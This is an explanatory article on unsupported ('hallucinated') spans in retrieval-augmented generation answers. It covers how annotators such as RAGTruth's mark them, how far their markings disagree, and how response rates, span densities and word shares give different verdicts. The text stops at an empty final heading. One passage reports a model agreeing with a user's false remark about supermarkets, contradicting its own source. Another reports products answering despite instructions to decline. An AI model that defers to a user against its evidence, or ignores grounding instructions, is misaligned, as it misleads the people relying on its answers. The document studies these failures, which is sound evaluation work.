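# Unsupported spans in retrieval-grounded answers: how they are measured, how common they are and where they fall

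## What it means for an answer to be grounded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search before it answers a question. A shop might use it to answer customers from its help pages, or a hospital to answer staff from its guidelines. An answer is grounded if those documents support everything it states. Many answers are supported except for a few words, such as a date, name or condition that is missing from the documents or contradicts them. Researchers often call such a stretch of words a hallucinated span, though "unsupported span" is plainer.

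### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system cuts its documents into short passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search program called the retriever picks the few passages that match it best, either by shared words or by comparing numerical summaries of meaning. The system puts these passages and the question into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then writes an answer.

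In their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe pasting retrieved passages into the prompt as the default. This leaves the model unchanged, so it works with any model that can take a longer prompt. In newer "agentic" systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but the stages are the same. If the final answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have had the passage and ignored it. Tang and colleagues point out that scoring only the final answer does not distinguish between these two failures.

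Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to address the weaknesses of internal (or parametric) knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can state without any documents. Developers cannot easily revise this knowledge, nobody can trace a statement to its source, and the model sometimes makes things up. Their system instead searched 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. To show that they could update it without retraining, they asked it about 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system got about 70% right with Wikipedia from the matching year and 12% or less with Wikipedia from the wrong year, so on these questions it mostly followed the documents.

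It did not have to. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, liken RAG to working with an open book instead of a closed one, and someone with an open book can still write from memory. The mathematics leaves the same room. In the notation of Lewis and colleagues, the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the probability

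p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question, z the retrieved text and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ the answer so far. The retrieved text is one of the things the probability depends on. It makes some words likelier and others less likely, but it forbids none, and the parameters that compute the probability still carry everything the model learned in training.

A generative model can write words that its retrieved passages don't contain, while an extractive system can only copy from them. Lewis and colleagues counted this freedom as an advantage. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, their model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, where an extractive system would score zero. A generative model can also combine several passages or use one that contains only clues to the answer, but the same freedom lets it produce spans that no passage supports.

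Commercial products also answer questions that their documents don't cover. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of them on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, asking each question three times. The right response was to decline, but CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash, in 98.1%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and the question set is tiny, so the ranking deserves some caution. But Google's product answered nearly every time despite an explicit instruction to keep to the documents, which included wording for declining.

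A user can also lead a model to contradict the text it was given. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave small models a computed description of a city neighbourhood. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, stated in two answers that the description of a Chicago district listed no supermarket. When the user then praised the easy walk to the supermarkets, the model agreed in eight of ten runs.

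The same model can also keep too strictly to its passages. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from its passages and then gave it three true but irrelevant ones. It declined in all 147 runs, although it answered correctly 83.7% of the time when it had no passages. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Perez had allowed general knowledge wherever the description had a gap and Fasolino allowed none. How closely a model keeps to its passages has to be measured for each system, because it can't be inferred from the use of RAG.

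### Grounded and true

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test for support. A source text P supports a statement s if a typical reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, if P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, a reader would accept that, according to P, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. P never gives his age, but the subtraction is easy. People disagree about how much inference to allow.

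The test does not cover whether P is true. Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate question, so a false statement can pass. Fasolino produced such cases by swapping Paris for Madrid in the retrieved passages, and the model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. A true statement can also fail. In an example that Perez constructed, an answer places a neighbourhood in the Marais, which is correct for that spot in Paris, but the description given to the model does not contain the name. A statement can also be both false and unsupported. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking tool, includes an answer that casts Brad Pitt in *Titanic*, while the reference text names Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars.

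| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the retrieved text** | George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The text gives both dates. | The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The altered text places it there. |
| **Not supported by the retrieved text** | The neighbourhood is in the Marais. The text does not name the district. | *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The text names Winslet and DiCaprio. |

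The error in the Madrid answer comes from the documents, so comparing the answer with them won't reveal it. The Marais answer is harder to judge. The addition does no harm to a user who only wants to know where they are, and one could reasonably call it helpful.

In *RAGTruth*, a large collection of human-annotated answers, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless count true but unsupported statements as errors. They argue that models get detailed facts wrong fairly often, partly because their internal knowledge can be out of date, and that RAG applications usually tell the model not to state facts without a reference. They also tag these spans separately, so that anyone who disagrees can exclude them.

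The trials by Do Rosario and colleagues give some idea of the risk. Across the three products, models answered 74 times when the documents lacked the answer, and 45 of those answers (61%) were correct. Of all the answers the products gave, 97% to 98% were correct. The sample of eighteen questions is small, and facts missing from the collected web page may be harder than average. Still, the gap is wide, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted all 45 unsupported answers as successes.

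Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both ungrounded and incorrect answers. Niu and colleagues use it for anything that departs from the retrieved text, true or not. Magesh and colleagues use it for a legal answer that is wrong or that falsely asserts that a source supports it, and they score correctness and groundedness separately. Hallucination rates from different studies can therefore measure different things.

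An answer can also be grounded even if the model produced some of its words from internal knowledge. When the system of Lewis and colleagues wrote about Hemingway, a retrieved document steered it towards the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The document's influence faded once the model had begun the title, and the experimenters found that the model could finish it from internal knowledge alone. The statement still counts as grounded because the title was in the document.

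### Claims and spans

There are two ways to divide an answer into pieces for checking. One is to divide it into claims, which are single statements drawn from the answer that someone can check separately. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for finding unsupported statements, requires a claim to make sense without the sentences around it and to keep every negation, quantity and date. This can mean rewriting the original sentence. For example, "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone adds who he was and when he was that age.

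A span is a verbatim stretch of the model's answer. It is unsupported if the retrieved text contradicts it or does not back it up, and the two cases have different names.

A contradicted span conflicts with the retrieved text. Niu and colleagues give an example from a question about preparing for an ultrasound scan. The passage recommended 3D scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and put the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model advised an appointment between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both numbers come from the passage, but the model attached the wrong range to the best pictures, and the annotators marked only those words.

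The retrieved text neither supports nor contradicts a baseless span. Niu and colleagues mention a restaurant description which states that the place takes credit cards. It may well take them, but the data about the restaurant contain nothing about credit cards.

### Five claims about a free trial

Yu and colleagues illustrate all of this with one short answer. A user asks about the rules for a free trial, and the search returns four sentences of policy:

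- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension, and paid plans do not.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
- The free trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The model replies in a single sentence that makes five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Label | What the policy contains |
|---|---|---|
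| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Only new users are eligible |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Users must verify their identity before activation |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported | The same figure |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | Supported | Three sentences that together give the plan, the eligible users and the length |
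| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Nothing on email support |

No single sentence of the policy supports the claim about the extension. A checker has to combine the sentence that limits extensions to the free-trial plan, the one about verified new users and the one that grants seven days. Someone who compared the claim with each sentence separately would wrongly call it unsupported. The answer also contradicts itself, since it waives verification and then offers the extension to verified users.

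In the illustration by Yu and colleagues, a program that grades the answer as a whole gives it a score of 0.32 and the verdict "hallucinated". The verdict is fair, but a user who discards the answer because of it loses the length of the trial and the terms of the extension, which are both correct. A user who keeps the answer doesn't know which parts to distrust. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. The answer contradicts the policy on verification, but the policy neither confirms nor rules out the promised email support, so the user would have to check elsewhere whether that promise is true.

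A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish this answer from a much better one. Yu and colleagues flag an answer if it contains even one unsupported claim, so they would still have flagged this one if the model had got everything right except the email support.

Checking each sentence separately would not help here. Google Cloud's tool treats each sentence as one claim and accepts it only if the reference text supports all of it. In its documentation, the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because the date is wrong, although the founders are right. The free-trial answer is a single sentence, so by that standard it is one ungrounded claim, and the result again doesn't show that the 14 days are correct.

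The finer labels matter most to people who treat the documents as the authority. A customer deciding whether to sign up needs to know that they can rely on the 14 days but not on the promise of email support. An auditor checking a deployed system needs to see the exact words that are unsupported, and either the policy line they contradict or a finding that they contradict none.

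## What counts as unsupported, and how well people agree

Careful readers don't always agree on which words in an answer lack support. Much of the later research relies on RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of answers in which paid annotators marked the unsupported words. Its definitions and omissions therefore carry over into many published error rates and the programs that developers train on it.

### How the RAGTruth annotators worked

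Niu and colleagues used three kinds of task. In question answering, the model received an everyday question from MS MARCO, a public question set, with three retrieved passages. In summarisation, it received a news article. In data-to-text writing, it had to write an overview of 100 to 200 words from a Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife business and up to three customer reviews. The record listed attributes such as parking, Wi-Fi and takeaway. Only question answering involves retrieved passages in the usual sense, but in all three tasks an annotator can compare the answer with a fixed text.

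The prompts varied in strictness. The question-answering prompt told the model to rely strictly on the passages and gave it a sentence to use when declining to answer. The overview prompt told it not to make up information, and the summary prompt gave only a word limit. The annotators nevertheless judged all three kinds of answer by the same definitions.

Six models from 2023 answered every prompt, producing nearly 18,000 answers: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The annotators came from a professional vendor, earned $25 an hour and had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source text and all six answers on one page, highlighted each unsupported span and assigned it to a category. Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and the answer went to a third review if their labels differed considerably.

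A span either conflicts with the source text or is baseless, and either kind can be evident or subtle. Evident errors, such as a wrong number or a misspelt name, are easy to verify. Subtle ones take closer reading, because the model has shifted the meaning or added an assumption. These examples come from the corpus.

| Category | Source text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 of the most seriously injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road | The team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
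| Subtle conflict | The government can refuse trademarks that are "immoral", "scandalous" or "disparaging" | The law prohibits marks that are "immoral, scandalous, or disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway | Customers can get takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the "amazing happy hour" | Happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

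The distinction between evident and subtle spans is less firm than the one between conflicting and baseless spans. Niu and colleagues describe subtle additions as inferred details, subjective assumptions or common norms. Their happy hour example fits because happy hour often runs from four to seven, but those hours are also a precise claim, and a customer who relied on them could arrive at the wrong time. Delivery is also a natural guess about a restaurant with takeaway, yet they labelled it evident. Counts that separate conflicting from baseless spans are therefore probably more dependable than counts that separate evident from subtle ones.

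### Hard cases

About 13.5% of the marked spans in RAGTruth have the separate tag "implicit_true", which means that the statement is unsupported but may be true. Niu and colleagues don't report checking whether each one is true. The share is much higher in question answering (29%) than in summaries (8%), probably because models can answer many everyday questions partly from internal knowledge.

Missing data causes a different problem. Some fields in the Yelp records are "null", which means nobody filled them in. If the outdoor seating field is null and the model writes that the restaurant has no outdoor seating, it has treated "unknown" as "no". Niu and colleagues marked such statements as evident baseless information, because the records normally express a negative as "False" or "No". They tagged these spans too, but the prompt for the overviews did not explain the convention to the models.

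Whether spans from null fields count as unsupported changes how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compare. In the data-to-text task, GPT-4 had 354 marked spans and GPT-3.5 had 384, but 209 of GPT-4's spans came from null fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without those, GPT-4 had 145 spans and GPT-3.5 had 315.

Inferences are harder to judge. A recipe in the corpus tells the cook to stir onions and other ingredients into mashed potatoes. The model wrote "cooked onions", and the annotators marked it as a subtle baseless addition, since the recipe only makes it likely that the onions are cooked. A reader would accept George Harrison's age, calculated from two dates, as supported because the dates guarantee it.

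That would be a workable rule, but Niu and colleagues don't word it consistently. Their definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details", while their instructions for detection programs exempt anything "inferred from" the source. The definition adds that such details can't be verified, so a calculated age shouldn't count as baseless, but this helps an annotator less with the onions.

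Generalisations can look like paraphrase. In a case Yu and colleagues describe, a news article calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the summary calls it a "common route" for people joining a terrorist group. The article contains nothing about how many people take that route, though an easy route may well be a common one. The original annotators marked nothing in the summary, but Yu and colleagues later marked it as baseless.

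A model can also turn a hedge into a fact. Another article in the corpus discusses whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, and notes that the fraternity would need to establish damages. The model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". A quick reader may miss the error because the parties and the legal issue match the source. The claim fails the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues because the article leaves open whether the fraternity suffered financial harm.

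### Strict and permissive standards

Under a strict standard, anything that the retrieved text doesn't support is an error, even if it is true. RAGTruth follows this standard, and so do Yu and colleagues. They do so partly because a model's internal knowledge may be wrong or out of date, and partly because a checker then needs only the answer and the documents and doesn't have to know the subject. Yu and colleagues regard this second property as a precondition for auditing a deployed system.

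Judging whether a claim is true is harder than judging whether documents support it, even for specialists. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people check chatbots' answers to medical questions against medical knowledge, with no fixed set of documents. When two medical experts judged the same section of an answer, they agreed 81% of the time on whether it contained an error. Fact-checkers who looked up published evidence agreed 67% of the time. The experts saw only sections that someone had already found suspicious, and they called most of them wrong, so they would often have agreed by chance. They scored 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If a standard excused unsupported additions that are true, checkers would face this difficulty in every check.

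The case for a permissive standard starts from what readers want. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, a collection of marked news and encyclopedic summaries, argue that users often value what a model adds through reasoning and general knowledge. They asked annotators to highlight every suspect span and give it one of three labels:

- Questionable: not clearly an error, so the verdict may depend on whom one asks.
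- Benign: clearly absent from the passage, but backed by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Unwanted: either contradicted by the passage, or neither supported by it, nor inferable from it, nor true.

By these definitions, "cooked onions" would probably be benign and the invented happy hour unwanted.

A defender of the strict standard can reply that neither addition has a source, so someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one is safe. General knowledge is also an unreliable check, because whether an addition is true may depend on the plan, the place or the date. A promise of priority email support, for example, could be correct for one subscription and wrong for another.

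Those who favor a permissive count can answer that a strict one treats a helpful gloss and an invention alike, and so can mislead anyone choosing a model. Results from Bao and colleagues, who labeled each summary by its worst span, give this some support. When they counted only unwanted spans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had errors in 48% of its summaries and tied for third best of ten models. When they also counted questionable and benign spans, its figure rose to 83% and it dropped to seventh. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst fault was benign. These percentages are far higher than the models would produce in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues kept passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries.

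The labels can also overlap. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that says water is odourless. They call the summary's claim a hallucination, although it is true. By their definitions it could count as benign, because world knowledge supports it, or as unwanted, because the passage contradicts it. It would not be benign for a customer whose water supplier had warned of a smell, because it would contradict the warning.

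The best compromise is to mark by the strict standard and tag the disputed spans. Users who prefer a looser standard can then filter out the tagged spans, whereas they couldn't recover spans that annotators never marked. RAGTruth does this for true statements and null fields. It has no tag for generalisations or for hedged claims restated as facts, so a user who wants to exclude those must reread the spans.

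### Why two annotators differ

The two RAGTruth annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% of the time on spans. Niu and colleagues don't explain how closely two spans had to match to count as the same, but several things would lower the span figure under any matching rule.

Annotators agree more easily on whether a whole answer is faulty than on which spans are unsupported. If one marks a wrong date in the first sentence and the other marks an invented name in the last, they agree that the answer is faulty but disagree about both spans. Similarly, one glaring error is enough for both to reject an answer, even if only one of them notices a subtler error further down.

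Annotators may also find the same error but mark different words. In the ultrasound answer, which gave the wrong weeks for the best pictures, the RAGTruth span covers both the range and the phrase "for the best pictures". An annotator could reasonably mark only the two numbers, since those need correcting, or only the phrase about the pictures, since 20 to 32 weeks is the right range for 3D scans in general. The span that Yu and colleagues added to the Turkey summary has the same difficulty. It is sixteen words long and begins with someone buying a visa, although their objection concerns only the "common route".

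Written guidelines don't remove the difference, because they differ too. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined human markings from six datasets, some of which favoured the shortest possible span while others favoured broad ones. In the same paper, a detector built on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, marked at least part of 74.9% of 10,066 human-marked spans. Where it marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the human ones, and where it marked too little, they were 31 words shorter. Although this compares a program with people, it gives an idea of how far two markings of the same error can differ.

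Annotators agree less on subtle cases even when they don't have to mark where a span starts and ends. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on whole summaries. Most of their eleven annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and the researchers had already removed passages full of sports terms that the annotators didn't know. For summaries that were either "consistent" with the passage or "unwanted", alpha was 0.749. It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was added as a third class, and to 0.582 when the third class was "questionable" instead and "benign" was merged with "consistent". All of these scores come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

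Chance explains only part of RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement. About 43% of the answers are flagged in the final labels, and two people who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree about half the time. In the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, by contrast, ordinary annotators agreed in 85% of paired judgements, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all of their agreement was on sections where neither annotator had found an error, and many of those sections contained one.

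That is a limit of any agreement score. Two annotators who overlook the same span agree perfectly about it.

### What later readers found

Two groups have since re-annotated RAGTruth answers, and both marked far more spans than the original annotators had. The smaller effort, Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*), covers 408 answers from the question-answering and summarisation tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, the original annotators had marked 86 spans in these answers, and two independent annotators later raised the number to 865.

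The tenfold increase is unlikely to hold for the whole corpus, because the 408 answers started with about 0.2 marked spans each, half the average for those two tasks across RAGTruth. Blue Guardrails also has a commercial reason to look hard for errors, though that doesn't make the added spans wrong. The company offers its own error detector, which is among the tools tested in its *Hallucination Detection Comparison*.

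In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published RAGTruth-Enhance, a larger re-annotated set of 2,675 answers from all three tasks. They had a language model audit the existing labels and kept the labels where its judgement matched. They checked a random 70 of those answers and found over 98% correctly labelled. The model's judgement differed from the existing labels on 1,546 answers, or 58%. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. They marked at least one span in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked nothing.

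They write that they uncovered "1.68× more" cases, which could mean either 1.68 or 2.68 times as many flagged answers as before. Only the first reading fits the numbers, so the re-annotation raised the number of flagged answers by about 68%. If the 676 newly flagged answers had brought the total to 2.68 times the original, the original annotators would have flagged only about 400. But the error rates that Niu and colleagues give for four of the six models on the test set imply about 583 flagged answers from those four alone. If the new total was 1.68 times the original, the original was about 1,000, which is plausible for all six.

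The authors also added 3,540 spans, which they sorted by type.

| Type of added span | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.62% | The easiest way into Syria becomes a "common route" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.42% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, which becomes "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.54% | Damages that the fraternity would need to establish become harm it "cannot demonstrate" |
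| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.08% | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.34% | |

Some of these are errors the original annotators missed. Their definition of an evident conflict includes incorrect numbers and misspelt names, so they should have marked the errors about the passengers and the plaintiff in 2024. If those examples are typical, the 1,186 spans with numeric errors or interference from prior knowledge (a third of the additions) would count as unsupported under almost any standard.

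Generalisations and inferences make up another 56%, and a stricter reading of the rule could explain much of the increase. The written rule had hardly changed. Both teams count true but unsupported statements, and the original category of subtle baseless information already includes inferred details. But each reader has to judge what goes beyond the text, and Yu and colleagues may have judged this more strictly than the first annotators did. Yu and colleagues don't separate spans the first annotators had missed from spans they had seen and accepted.

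One can still estimate a minimum increase. Yu and colleagues put the new total at 3.1 times the original number of spans, which implies about 1,700 original spans if the ratio is read in the same way as the 1.68. Leaving out all the added generalisations, inferences and spans under "other" would leave 1,186 added spans, enough to raise the original count by about 70%.

The annotators and their tools had also changed. The first annotators read six answers at a time without help from a program. RAGTruth-Enhance reviewed answers where a model had already disagreed with the label, so its reviewers knew that each label was in doubt. The same team had also built a detector, which it later tested against its own labels. A detector that flags a lot of text will look more precise on a benchmark with more marked errors.

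Help from a model does find real errors that annotators miss, though. Cecil and Freedman used flags from ordinary annotators and GPT-5 to select 834 suspect sections for medical experts to review. The sections were already under suspicion and the errors were of medical fact, but in about 70% of the comparisons the expert found an error where the annotator had seen none, while the reverse happened in under 3%.

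GPT-5 also missed errors, and the expert confirmed at least one in 21% of the sections. RAGTruth-Enhance probably has similar omissions, because it checked only 70 of the 1,129 answers where the model agreed with the old label. Even one mistake in a sample of 70 is compatible with an error rate of several per cent.

Human annotators can mark too much as well as too little. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify why their detector had completely missed 2,524 of the human spans. It attributed 64% of these misses to mistakes by the human annotators, which would be about 16% of all the human spans in the comparison. Huang and Lane treat the shares as approximate because no person checked the classifications, and a model from the same family as the detector may make the same errors.

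## How marked spans become a rate

Researchers commonly use four measures to summarize the unsupported spans that annotators mark in a set of answers. The same marks can make a system look nearly faultless or badly unreliable, depending on which measure a paper reports.

### Four rates for one answer

Take an invented leaflet for a cough syrup. Adults are to take 10 ml every six hours, with at most four doses in a day, to shake the bottle well before each dose and to keep it below 25 degrees. The leaflet contains nothing about taste. A model that has the leaflet writes this answer, with the unsupported spans in bold:

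> Adults should take **20** ml every six hours, with at most four doses in a day. Shake the bottle well before each dose and keep it below 25 degrees. The syrup **has a cherry flavour that many people find pleasant**.

The answer has 40 words, including a contradicted span of one word and a baseless span of nine. It makes seven claims, about the dose, the interval, the daily maximum, shaking, storage, the flavour and the flavour's popularity. Three of them (the dose and the two about flavour) are unsupported.

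For a set of N answers, let wᵢ be the number of words in answer i, sᵢ the number of unsupported spans, uᵢ the number of words inside those spans, cᵢ the number of checked claims and bᵢ the number of unsupported claims.

| Rate | Formula | The syrup answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | (answers with sᵢ ≥ 1) / N | 1/1 = 100% |
| Span density | 100 × Σsᵢ / Σwᵢ | 100 × 2/40 = 5 spans per hundred words |
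| Unsupported word share | Σuᵢ / Σwᵢ | 10/40 = 25% |
| Claim rate | Σbᵢ / Σcᵢ | 3/7 = 43% |

The response rate of a single answer can only be 0 or 100%, so it becomes informative only over many answers.

The finer rates depend on where people set the boundaries of claims and spans. A checker who treats the flavour and its popularity as one claim gets a claim rate of 2/6, or 33%, and one who checks whole sentences gets 2/3, or 67%. An annotator who marks "take 20 ml every six hours" instead of just "20" raises the unsupported word share from 25% to 37.5% without changing the span density.

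Some tools report the share of claims that are supported instead of the share that are unsupported. RAGAs, an evaluation method that Shen (2026) describes in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, splits an answer into claims, has a language model check each one against the retrieved text and reports the supported fraction as a "faithfulness score". The syrup answer would score 57%.

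### One corpus, several verdicts

RAGTruth shows how much the rates differ on real answers. Its models date from 2023 and its annotators missed many spans, so the counts are more useful for comparing the rates with each other than for judging current systems. The densities below are calculated from the totals that Niu and colleagues report.

| Task | Answers | Answers with a span | Response rate | Spans | Mean words per answer | Spans per hundred words |
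|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 1,724 | 29.1% | 2,927 | 119 | 0.41 |
| Data-to-text | 6,198 | 4,254 | 68.6% | 9,290 | 159 | 0.94 |
| Summarisation | 5,658 | 1,686 | 29.8% | 2,072 | 112 | 0.33 |
| All | 17,790 | 7,664 | 43.1% | 14,289 | 131 | 0.61 |

The error rate can accurately be reported as 43% of answers or as one unsupported span in every 163 words. The figures differ so much because a single unsupported span is enough to flag an answer, and an answer is long enough to have many chances of containing one.

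The choice of rate also changes which model comes out best.

| Model | Flagged in question answering (of 989) | Flagged in data-to-text (of 1,033) | Flagged in summarisation (of 943) | All flagged (of 2,965) | All spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 272 | 54 | 401 (13.5%) | 533 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 290 | 74 | 406 (13.7%) | 485 |
| Llama 2 7B | 510 | 888 | 434 | 1,832 (61.8%) | 3,302 |
| Llama 2 13B | 399 | 983 | 295 | 1,677 (56.6%) | 3,799 |
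| Llama 2 70B | 320 | 863 | 212 | 1,395 (47.0%) | 2,608 |
| Mistral 7B | 378 | 958 | 617 | 1,953 (65.9%) | 3,562 |

The 42 for GPT-4 is a correction. Niu and colleagues print 48, but then GPT-4's row adds up to 412 instead of their total of 406, and the question-answering column to 1,730 instead of 1,724. With 42, both sums match the printed totals. Shen, using a slightly smaller set of the same answers, reports a response rate of 4.4% for GPT-4 on 961 answers, which also comes to 42.

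GPT-4 has the fewest spans, so Niu and colleagues describe it as the model that hallucinated least often, but GPT-3.5 has slightly fewer flagged answers. Mistral 7B has the most flagged answers, and Llama 2 13B has the most spans.

In the data-to-text task, the number of spans and their density rank the two models differently. GPT-4 produced slightly fewer spans than GPT-3.5, but Niu and colleagues report a higher density for it, 0.27 per hundred words against 0.18. The likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote less. The counts and densities imply overviews of about 127 words from GPT-4 and about 206 from GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 had a similar number of spans in far more text. Whether its lower density makes its overviews better depends on whether the extra text was useful to the reader.

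### Frequent errors and long errors

Data-to-text writing looks far worse than question answering by response rate, but the two tasks are almost level by share of unsupported words. Huang and Lane converted RAGTruth's test answers to a common format for SHAM-Bench and found that 4.0% of the words in an average data-to-text answer were unsupported, against 4.1% in question answering.

The test answers differ from the rest of the corpus. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, counted the answers with marked spans in each part. In the test set, 64.3% of data-to-text answers contained a marked span, but only 17.8% of question-answering ones did, compared with about 31% in the training set. Niu and colleagues drew the 150 test questions at random, but random selection would very rarely produce such a large gap between the two sets. Whatever the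 cause, a rate from the test set can't be used as the rate for the whole corpus.

Data-to-text answers (business overviews) in the test set were more than three times as likely as question-answering answers to contain an unsupported span. The two tasks can still have matching shares of unsupported words because the flagged question-answering answers contained much more unsupported text. They averaged about 39 unsupported words each, compared with about 11 for flagged data-to-text answers. Unsupported words made up a little over a fifth of a typical flagged question-answering answer and about 6% of a flagged data-to-text answer.

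The errors differ by task. A model writing an overview of a restaurant lists its attributes and can get one wrong in a few words. A model answering an everyday question may add whole sentences of advice that the passages don't contain. The response rate is more useful for deciding how many answers need a human check, because a reviewer has to open every faulty answer, while the word share is more useful to an editor estimating how much text to cut.

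### How long the spans are

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured span lengths across all of RAGTruth. For this measurement, each token is a whole word, which counts as unsupported if more than half of its characters lie inside a marked span. This produced 13,277 unbroken runs of unsupported words, fewer than the original 14,289 spans, probably because some neighbouring spans merged and some tiny ones disappeared in the conversion.

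| Span length | Share of spans |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 10.5% |
| 2 to 5 words | 40.6% |
| 6 to 20 words | 39.8% |
| More than 20 words | 9.2% |

The median span is 5 words long, but the mean is 9.4 because a minority of long spans raises it. Spans of up to five words make up half of all spans but contain at most 23% of the unsupported words, while the longest 9% of spans contain at least a fifth. A system that stopped producing long unsupported spans could therefore reduce its share of unsupported words considerably with almost no change in its span density.

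Unsupported words also cluster. Itkin found that the word after an unsupported word was unsupported 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the word after a supported one. This clustering lowers the response rate, which is the share of answers with at least one unsupported word. About 5.6% of all words are unsupported, and if they were scattered at random, more than 99.9% of 131-word answers would contain at least one.

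Itkin argues that unsupported words cluster because, once a model departs from the source, its error becomes part of the text it continues from. That may well happen, but the labels would show clustering anyway because people mark phrases. An annotator who highlights a nine-word remark about cherry flavour creates eight pairs of neighbouring unsupported words from one error. The figures therefore show that errors take up phrases, but can't show whether one false claim makes the next more likely.

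### Pooling and averaging

Word shares from many answers can be pooled or averaged. Pooling divides the total number of unsupported words by the total number of words, as in the formula above, so every word has equal weight. Averaging works out each answer's own share first and then takes the mean, (1/N) × Σ(uᵢ/wᵢ), so every answer has equal weight.

Suppose a 20-word answer has no unsupported words and a 180-word answer has 20. The pooled share is 20/200, or 10%. The individual answers' shares are 0% and 11.1%, which average 5.6%.

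For RAGTruth's question-answering test set, Huang and Lane report a mean of 7.1 unsupported words in answers that average 131.5 words. Dividing the first number by the second gives a pooled rate of 5.4%, whereas their average of each answer's unsupported share is 4.1%. The pooled rate is higher because longer answers tended to have larger unsupported shares. In data-to-text, both methods give 4.0%, so length made little difference. Question answering therefore has the higher pooled rate, although annotators flagged its answers less than a third as often as data-to-text answers.

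Counting characters instead of words gives the same pooled figures. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) report character shares of 5.4% for the question-answering test set and 2.9% for summaries, both matching the pooled word shares from SHAM-Bench. They report 8.6% for the question-answering answers used to train their detector, so the test set has a lower share of marked text by this measure too.

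The choice between averaging and pooling matters more when a dataset mixes different kinds of text. SHAM-Bench includes RAGTruth and 1,995 summaries written by systems that predate current language models. These older summaries average 20.5 words, and nearly half of each is unsupported. Over all the summaries in SHAM-Bench, the averaged share is 29.4% and the pooled share is 14.5%, because averaging gives each short summary as much weight as a long one.

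Huang and Lane even use both methods in one column of their statistics. Their rates for individual tasks are averages, but the 10.8% for the whole benchmark is pooled, from 10.5 unsupported words in 97.1. Calculated the same way as the task rates, it would be 20.6%.

### Length and independence

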